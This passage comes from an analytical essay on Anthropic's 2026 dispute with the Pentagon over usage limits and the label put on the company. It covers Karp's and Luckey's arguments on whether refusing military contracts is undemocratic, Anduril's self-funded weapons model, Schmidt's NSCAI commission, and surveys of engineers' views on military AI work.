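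Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the label remains in effect in the meantime. Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, writing in late November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

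### What Karp and Luckey made of it

Karp responded mainly by warning, at an investors' conference in early March, that an industry which takes white-collar jobs and is also seen to "screw the military" will end up nationalized, because left and right will both turn on it. He called anyone who doubted this "retarded", which got most of the attention. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, explained that Karp had a stake in the dispute because Palantir's AI platform depends on models from other companies, Claude was among the best of them, and losing it meant rebuilding products in the middle of contracts.

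His warning is about political risk and does not show that Anthropic was wrong. The danger was real, since the government did threaten to compel Anthropic. But the government then found other suppliers, which was much easier than taking over a company.

Palantir's interests had also changed since 2019. Google's exit from Maven, which Karp condemned, had helped his business, but in 2026 the company refusing was one of his own suppliers. American customers, public and private, bring in 77 percent of Palantir's revenue, Fortune (2026) reported, and government contracts make up a large share of its business. Palantir sells other companies' models to the Pentagon, so it gains if those models come without conditions.

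On surveillance, Karp told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'*, that there was "never a sense that these products would be used domestically" and that the terms the Pentagon wanted concerned only foreigners in wartime. His account is somewhat credible because he had taken part in the talks, though he declined to describe them. If he is right, Anthropic's surveillance limit would not have blocked anything the Pentagon wanted to do. That makes the limit look unnecessary, but it also makes the Pentagon's refusal to accept it harder to explain.

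He then said he favored limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and that companies should impose them on themselves through a consortium that would declare "what we're not going to do". He thought the military should have "wide license", because China, Russia and Iran will build these tools regardless. The consortium proposal fits badly with his 2019 essay, written seven years earlier, which argued that Silicon Valley's executives had no business settling how an agency such as ICE enforces the law.

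Luckey told the New York Post that anyone who wants a defense company to go beyond what the law requires in choosing its customers does not believe in "this democratic experiment" and wants a "corporatocracy". He said that if Google's way of thinking had prevailed, Silicon Valley executives would have had more power over foreign policy than the president (quoted in Angelo (2026), *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He told Axios that he would have reacted to Anthropic even more forcefully than the Pentagon did.

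He also argued that if every supplier writes its own restrictions, the Pentagon gets "a patchwork of different regulations", and planners have to check each operation against five companies' rules. This practical point deserves more attention than the slogan, and it gives the Pentagon a good reason to prefer uniform terms and turn down suppliers who will not accept them. But it does not show that a supplier who asks for different terms is attacking democracy.

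### Does refusing a contract overrule anyone?

Karp and Luckey both argue that elected officials decide on the use of force, that a company overrules those officials by refusing to supply them, and that refusal is therefore undemocratic.

Almost nobody in the dispute denies that elected officials should decide. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeated in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that operational choices belong to the military. But the demand that Anthropic refused came from Hegseth, a Trump appointee, and Congress had passed no law requiring it. A columnist for Deseret News (2026), answering Karp's manifesto, noted that nobody had consulted Congress about the war with Iran and that only 37 percent of Americans thought it justified. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick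 comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was itself divided over Anthropic. None of this gives a software company the right to decide on wars, but it does mean that obeying the Pentagon is not always the same as obeying the voters.

The claim that refusal overrules the government is the weakest. Google's departure did not end Maven, which Palantir took over. Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that everything on Palantir's version of Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him saying that some users liked the replacements better. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the change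 was complete and had not affected operations. Both men had reason to play down the trouble. Still, their account undercuts Karp and Luckey's charge, because a government that can replace a supplier within months without harm has kept its power to decide.

The answer changes if only one company can do the work. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the military could use in classified settings, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran because nothing else was ready. A company in that position could cripple an operation by switching off its product, whatever the president wanted. Michael's alarm was reasonable while this lasted, even if his reading of Anthropic's question to Palantir was not.

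Anthropic did not use that power. Amodei offered to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost, with engineers to help, until it had switched to another supplier. The problem came from the Pentagon's buying habits at least as much as from the company's principles. Michael called it a mistake to rely on a single model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", since that model might also have fallen behind its rivals. His remedy was to sign up several suppliers. A second supplier protects the government if the first goes bankrupt or ships a bad software update, as well as if it refuses work on principle.

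A supplier that keeps working with the military under its own rules may be a bigger problem for Karp's side than one that leaves. Google had no further say over drone footage after it left Maven, but a company that keeps retraining a model in daily military use can still influence what the military is able to do. The appeals court's majority worried about this influence. That concern is a reason to settle the terms before relying on a product and to buy elsewhere if the two sides cannot agree, which Amodei had already accepted the Pentagon could do.

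A joint refusal by all capable companies would threaten elected authority most, because no replacement could step in. Nobody has yet organized such a refusal against the Pentagon. The closest thing is Karp's own consortium, which would leave domestic agencies with no other supplier.

Frustrating a policy is not necessarily undemocratic. Democracies leave many choices to private people, including whom to work for, and Karp granted this when he wrote that no company should have to work for the government. Unlike the Marine in his argument, Google's engineers had not volunteered to serve or sworn an oath. If Congress thinks a technology is too important to leave to its makers' consent, it can pass a law that companies must obey, as it did with the Defense Production Act, and voters can hold its members responsible. Voters have less control when an official puts a national-security label on a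 company that turned down a contract term. If the courts allow that, Karp's concession means much less than it did in 2019.

### Choosing customers

Luckey said he would follow "whoever the United States government tells me that I can and cannot sell to". Taken literally, this rule forbids a company from selling to a country under sanctions but does not require it to sell to the Pentagon. The rule would count against Anthropic only if it also required companies to serve their own government on any lawful terms, and Luckey offered no argument for that.

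Palantir also chooses its customers on grounds beyond the law, which is corporatocracy by Luckey's standard. In its 2020 listing documents, it ruled out sales to the Chinese Communist Party as inconsistent with its culture and mission, and Karp wants employees who are "on the side of the West". Karp could reply that turning away an adversary helps American policy while turning away the Pentagon hinders it. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about which governments deserve help, and the Google petitioners were making the same kind of judgment.

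Michael Posner, who directs a center on business and human rights at New York University, made this objection soon after Karp's 2019 essay. He wrote in *How Palantir Falls Short of Responsible Corporate Conduct* that companies like Palantir "decide with whom they do business" and must answer for the harm that follows. He argued that obeying the law is "necessary but insufficient". His argument does not resolve Karp's worry that the moral views of executives from a small, unrepresentative elite affect everyone. But a company that declines government work is controlling its own conduct, and the government can still go ahead without it.

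Even the minimum duty Karp sets, that a company must not knowingly let its products be used illegally, is hard to meet under an "all lawful purposes" clause. Someone has to judge what is lawful, and on a classified network the supplier usually cannot see what the military is doing. A chief executive who took this duty seriously would have to ask about particular uses, and Michael was alarmed when he thought Anthropic had done so.

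Some Palantir employees and former employees have rejected Karp's view. By early 2020 some employees had protested against the ICE work. In 2025, the year Palantir won a $30 million contract to build software that tracks deportations, 13 former employees published an open letter criticizing its work for the Trump administration. A letter from so few people, all of whom had left, is weak evidence of what current staff think, though Karp had told staff who disagreed with the company to leave. The signatories objected to work that Palantir's executives had agreed to do without asking voters.

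## Two remedies: new weapons companies and a national partnership

Engineers may have the right to refuse military work, but the country may be weaker if enough of them do. Palmer Luckey and Eric Schmidt both thought the military lacked the best engineers, but they proposed different remedies. Luckey founded a company for people willing to build weapons. Schmidt chaired a commission that asked government, industry and universities to work together, with most of the burden on the government.

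### Anduril's founding argument

Luckey started Anduril in 2017 with four co-founders, including Trae Stephens, a partner at Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund. In August 2018, two months after Google decided to leave Maven, Luckey and Stephens published an essay in The Washington Post. They argued that whichever country leads in AI will set the rules for its use, so companies that withdraw from defense work help Russia and China. On his website, Luckey wrote that getting smart about national security would often mean "picking sides".

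This conclusion follows only if a country has to put its best engineers on military work to lead in AI, but Google was a leader in civilian AI while it was leaving Maven. The argument is stronger for weapons, because a country that builds none has little to bargain with when others negotiate limits on them. But a country with the best weapons can press for strict rules or no rules, so an engineer who wants limits also has to trust the government to seek them.

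*Why Anduril's Palmer Luckey thinks Google and Apple refuse to work with...* (Meyer and Murray, 2022) quotes a fuller account that Luckey gave at a conference in July 2022. He said he had gone into defense because the big contractors were not building what the country needed against Russia and China, the big technology companies had decided not to work with the military, and start-ups were not filling the gap. Only the second reason concerns refusal. Research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lends some support to his complaint about the contractors. It found that very few of the world's 50 largest defense companies were investing in or buying private AI companies.

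Luckey did not think ethics explained why Google and Apple stayed away from military work. He called ideology a "smoke screen" and said that "nobody wants to lose access to the Chinese market and Chinese capital". That may be true of Apple, which makes and sells vast numbers of phones in China, but it is a poor explanation for Google. By 2022 Google had given up its Beijing AI center and its Chinese search engine, and it joined the Pentagon's cloud contract five months after Luckey spoke. Luckey also acknowledged that Microsoft, which does research in China, was working with the Pentagon. In any case, the engineers who forced Google out of Maven were not responsible for its sales in China.

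He also said that after Russia invaded Ukraine, people who had called him evil contacted him to say they had been wrong, though he feared they would lose interest once the war left the news. Anduril had met hostility before. Its former communications adviser, writing in Pirate Wires (2024), recalled that an investor received angry texts about a "fascist" investment and that Cornell University provided armed police escorts for a recruiting session because of threats. Both accounts come from people who have a stake in a story in which Anduril was scorned at first and later proved right.

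### Building weapons before the government orders them

Luckey blames much of what is wrong with American weapons on the way the Pentagon pays its suppliers. Under a "cost-plus" contract, the government covers a company's costs and adds a fee, so the company earns more when the work is slow and expensive. He told the Hoover Institution (2026) that he first saw this as a teenager at an army-funded research center, where he worked on virtual-reality therapy for traumatized veterans. A contractor who found a way to make a $6 million product for $3 million would lose money.

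Anduril instead decides what to build, pays for the development and sells the finished product. Luckey's best example is the Fury, an autonomous fighter jet for the Air Force. He said Anduril put $900 million of its own money into the aircraft and its factory, won the contract over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and flew the jet 556 days after signing. He also claimed that Anduril's most mature products have profit margins of about 40 percent and sell at a tenth of competitors' prices. The company as a whole does not make a profit, because it spends the money on new products. Investors who value it at around $60 billion have so far accepted that.

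Luckey admitted that the model has limits. No company can build a $14 billion aircraft carrier in the hope that the Navy will want it, and he thought the government should stay involved in nuclear weapons. He also did not want private laboratories to develop defenses against biological weapons unsupervised, since a company with a cure to sell might gain from an outbreak. Anduril has a milder form of this incentive in its ordinary business. It spent $900 million on a jet with few possible buyers, so it needs the Pentagon to believe that such jets are necessary. Luckey has described a war in which Taiwan falls within weeks, and he may be right about the danger, but he also profits if officials believe him.

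Anduril's big advantage as an answer to employee activism is that neither side has to give in. Engineers who object to weapons work can stay at Google, and those who accept it can join a company that does it openly. Luckey wants to recruit people from advertising and entertainment companies, and he told the Hoover Institution that many smart people "rise to the occasion" once the Pentagon has briefed them on the threat. About 1,000 of Anduril's 7,000 employees are veterans, and some staff work on its systems in the field, including in the Middle East.

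Stephens, now Anduril's executive chairman, returned to the subject a month after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. *Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together* (Stephens, 2026) blames both a "broken bureaucracy" and an "unelected tyranny of technologists". This is more even-handed than Luckey's attack on corporate power, which targeted companies that refuse military work. But Stephens wants Congress and Silicon Valley to "govern and build together", which would give a part in governing to arms manufacturers, who are also unelected technologists.

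### The commission's idea of shared responsibility

Congress created Schmidt's commission, the NSCAI, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 and told its 15 members to consider the "methods and means" of advancing AI for the country's security and defense. Robert Work was vice chair.

Four of the others came from large cloud-computing companies. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud, and Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft. Chris Darby headed In-Q-Tel, an investment fund backed by the CIA, which the venture investor Gilman Louie had run before him. William Mark and Kenneth Ford came from research institutes, and Steve Chien came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. José-Marie Griffiths was a university president, and Jason Matheny directed CSET. Mignon Clyburn was a former telecommunications official,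 and Katharina McFarland was a former Pentagon purchasing official.

NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) called on business leaders and officials to "build a shared sense of responsibility" for Americans' security. The commissioners said industry should help the government spot trends, counter foreign threats and find experts, while the government should set clear standards for responsible use and rebuild trust by being more open.

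The commissioners described the employees' objections without condemning them. They wrote that some tech workers, worried about military uses of their work, had asked employers to limit or avoid business with the Pentagon, while other companies had embraced it. They listed this among several disagreements in "a period of uncertainty and debate". They also mentioned Maven as a tool that spares analysts from staring at screens for hours, without mentioning Google's departure. A year earlier, Work had attacked Google's employees, but the text he signed here contains no similar attack.

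They came closest to a rebuke in a general remark that "inaction on AI development raises as many ethical challenges as AI deployment". They feared that debate would "paralyze" AI development and saw an ethical duty to field safe systems faster, partly to reduce civilian casualties. A Google petitioner could fairly take this as criticism, but the argument is about the harm of delay and does not accuse anyone of disloyalty.

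In his February 2021 Senate testimony, *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, Schmidt (2021) warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, but he did not complain about employees. He said that American technology companies "are not instruments of state power" and counted this among the country's values, whereas Thiel had treated Google's independence from the national interest as a fault.

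### What the commission proposed

Schmidt and Work introduced NSCAI's *Final Report* of March 2021 with a warning that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called the government's shortage of skilled people the "single greatest inhibitor" to using AI for national security. They proposed a Digital Service Academy to train future officials and a civilian reserve of technologists. The *Final Report* also recommended a corps for technologists already in government, modeled on the Army's medical corps, and easier immigration for experts. None of these measures depends on persuading engineers who object to weapons, and the executive summary does not mention employee protests.

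The Pentagon was to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with shared computing systems and data, a trained workforce and faster purchasing. Schmidt wanted it to raise its spending on AI research from about $1.5 billion a year to at least $8 billion by then. He told the senators that the Pentagon's problem was "not innovation, but innovation adoption". Its budget process, which dates from the 1960s, pays for basic research and finished weapons but leaves little for the prototypes in between. As NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had explained, a technology can stall before anyone tests it in realistic conditions if no program has planned money for it when it leaves the laboratory. Anduril covers this gap with its investors' money, which few small companies could do.

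The commission sided with the Pentagon on autonomous weapons. It said well-designed and tested systems could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorized their use, and it trusted the Pentagon's existing reviews to ensure this. It opposed a global ban as neither feasible nor in America's interest, but wanted international testing standards and a pledge that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Its condition of human authorization for autonomous weapons lets a commander approve a weapon's use before it has found its target, whereas Anthropic's later limit concerned who selects and attacks each target.

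Congress acted early on some of the cheaper ideas. The defense act for fiscal 2021 created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers outside the biggest companies access to computing power and data. The act also allowed the defense secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology, though without the intelligence officials the commission wanted on it. It supported a pilot for more flexible software budgets as well. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) thanked Congress for these steps but still asked for the academy and the reserve, which the commission had first proposed in 2020, and for a technology council led by the vice president.

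The government later took other steps that the commission, among many others, had urged. Congress subsidized chip factories in 2022, and in November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The goal of readiness by 2025 was partly met. By early 2026 the military was using AI in its operations, but Claude was still the only AI model it relied on for classified work.

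### Who advised the government to buy

Critics objected that many of the people telling the government to buy more technology worked for companies that sold it. Schmidt told the senators that the military could already find much of what it needed on the commercial market and should "buy more of it". The National AI Research Resource was to run on a "federation of cloud platforms", and four commissioners came from companies that own such platforms. Those four companies later shared the Pentagon's cloud contract. Few other companies could have done the work, so the award does not show that the commission influenced it.

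Schmidt's investments drew the sharpest criticism. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and his investment firms had put money into dozens of AI companies while he chaired the commission. Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, called this a conflict of interest even if it was legal. Schmidt's spokesperson said he had followed all the disclosure rules, but the public could not see his disclosures. Schmidt had also backed Rebellion Defense, a military software start-up, and after the commission closed he went into business making drones for Ukraine.

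The commissioners told Congress that they had "operated in a transparent manner", but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had to sue the commission for its records. A federal judge ruled in 2019 and 2020 that the laws on public records and open meetings applied to the commission. Its defenders can reply that Congress and the executive branch chose the members for their expertise, and that people who understand large AI systems mostly work for companies that sell them. The research resource was also meant to help the big companies' smaller rivals. But a panel with so many suppliers on it would be inclined to blame the government's purchasing rules and overlook the suppliers' reluctance, so its diagnosis needs support from other sources.

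### Was ethics or procurement the main barrier?

Some of that support is historical. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes how mergers reduced more than 75 American defense companies to five, which now receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract spending. Shyam Sankar of Palantir traces the separation of commercial technology from defense to a 1993 Pentagon dinner where officials told contractors to expect such mergers. If he is right, it began 25 years before the Maven petition. Nurkin and Konaev (2022), in *Eye to eye in AI*, also named bureaucracy, purchasing processes and organizational culture as the main obstacles to military use of AI.

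In 2018, Eric Gillespie of Govini said that only two of the top 100 AI companies worked with the Pentagon. His figure doesn't show how many refused, because it does not separate them from companies that never tried or that gave up on the paperwork. Few companies refused openly. Axios' *A power shift in AI funding may hobble the U.S.* (2018) reported that two more companies had joined Google in turning down military and police surveillance work.

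For the CSET paper *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies in spring 2020 and received 160 responses. Of those who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 percent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. When respondents were asked to give the best reason for declining such work in their own words, the most common answer was ethical, with 59 percent mentioning doing harm. Limits on research, such as publication restrictions and bureaucracy, came next.

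Respondents' willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. The researchers gave each respondent one of five hypothetical contracts. Of those offered a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent for headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in combat. Each group had only about 20 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference also held when the researchers combined the American and international versions.

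The warnings about China meant to win over engineers may appeal mainly to those who already favor Pentagon work. When Aiken and colleagues asked what would make respondents more willing to take such work, 40 percent of those who already felt positive about it chose an increased threat from foreign adversaries, compared with 9 percent of those who felt negative. The objectors were more interested in projects without combat uses.

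RAND, a research institute that often works for the Pentagon, ran a larger survey and published it in 2022 as *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. According to Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley...*, RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. The engineers worked at three large Silicon Valley companies or at defense contractors, or had studied at leading computer science departments. More than 75 percent of each group saw China and Russia as serious threats, and nearly 90 percent of all respondents thought force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. About a third of the engineers at the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

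Respondents gave these answers before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so Luckey's friends were probably unusual if they needed the war to persuade them that defense can be legitimate. The war may have mattered more because it made a principle people already accepted feel urgent. RAND also found that fewer than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20 percent of engineers at defense contractors. Roughly one in seven Anduril employees is a veteran, so in this respect the company looks much more like the contractors it wants to replace than like Google.

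Both surveys have serious weaknesses. Only 4 percent of the people CSET contacted replied, and only 1.1 percent of those RAND contacted, so people with strong views or no interest may be over- or underrepresented. The Pentagon paid for RAND's study, according to the Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, and CSET's director sat on Schmidt's commission. Neither survey shows what engineers have thought since the disputes of 2026. Still, in both surveys, most engineers who answered would accept some military work, and many objected to particular uses. CSET reports that 71 percent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

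The engineers are close to the public on this point. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (February 2026) reported that 79 percent of 1,976 American adults polled wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The share was the same among Democrats and Republicans.

Procurement was therefore probably the larger barrier for the Pentagon as a whole, because most of what it wanted from AI companies did not involve killing, and most engineers did not object to that work. Ethics mattered more for weapons and targeting, so refusal is a much bigger problem for a company like Anduril than for one that sells cloud storage, and better purchasing rules would not solve it.

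Faster purchasing may even add to the objectors' concerns. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has criticized the rules on AI risk as inadequate from the start, while the Pentagon fast-tracks contracts for experimental drones. CNAS (2026) proposed a newer form of partnership, in which the government alone is responsible for security but draws on AI companies' technical knowledge when it makes rules. CNAS thought Anthropic had overreached by asking for restrictions beyond the law, but it also wanted the national security agencies to reveal enough of their methods to prove that they obey the law.

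A partnership between executives and officials would still leave out the people who protested. RAND found that tech workers trusted tech company heads almost as little as they trusted elected officials, according to *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a reprint of the findings by UNDEF, an Argentine defense university. RAND's researchers suggested that the Pentagon talk to the engineers directly about how it intends to use AI, but that has become harder since the work moved to classified networks.
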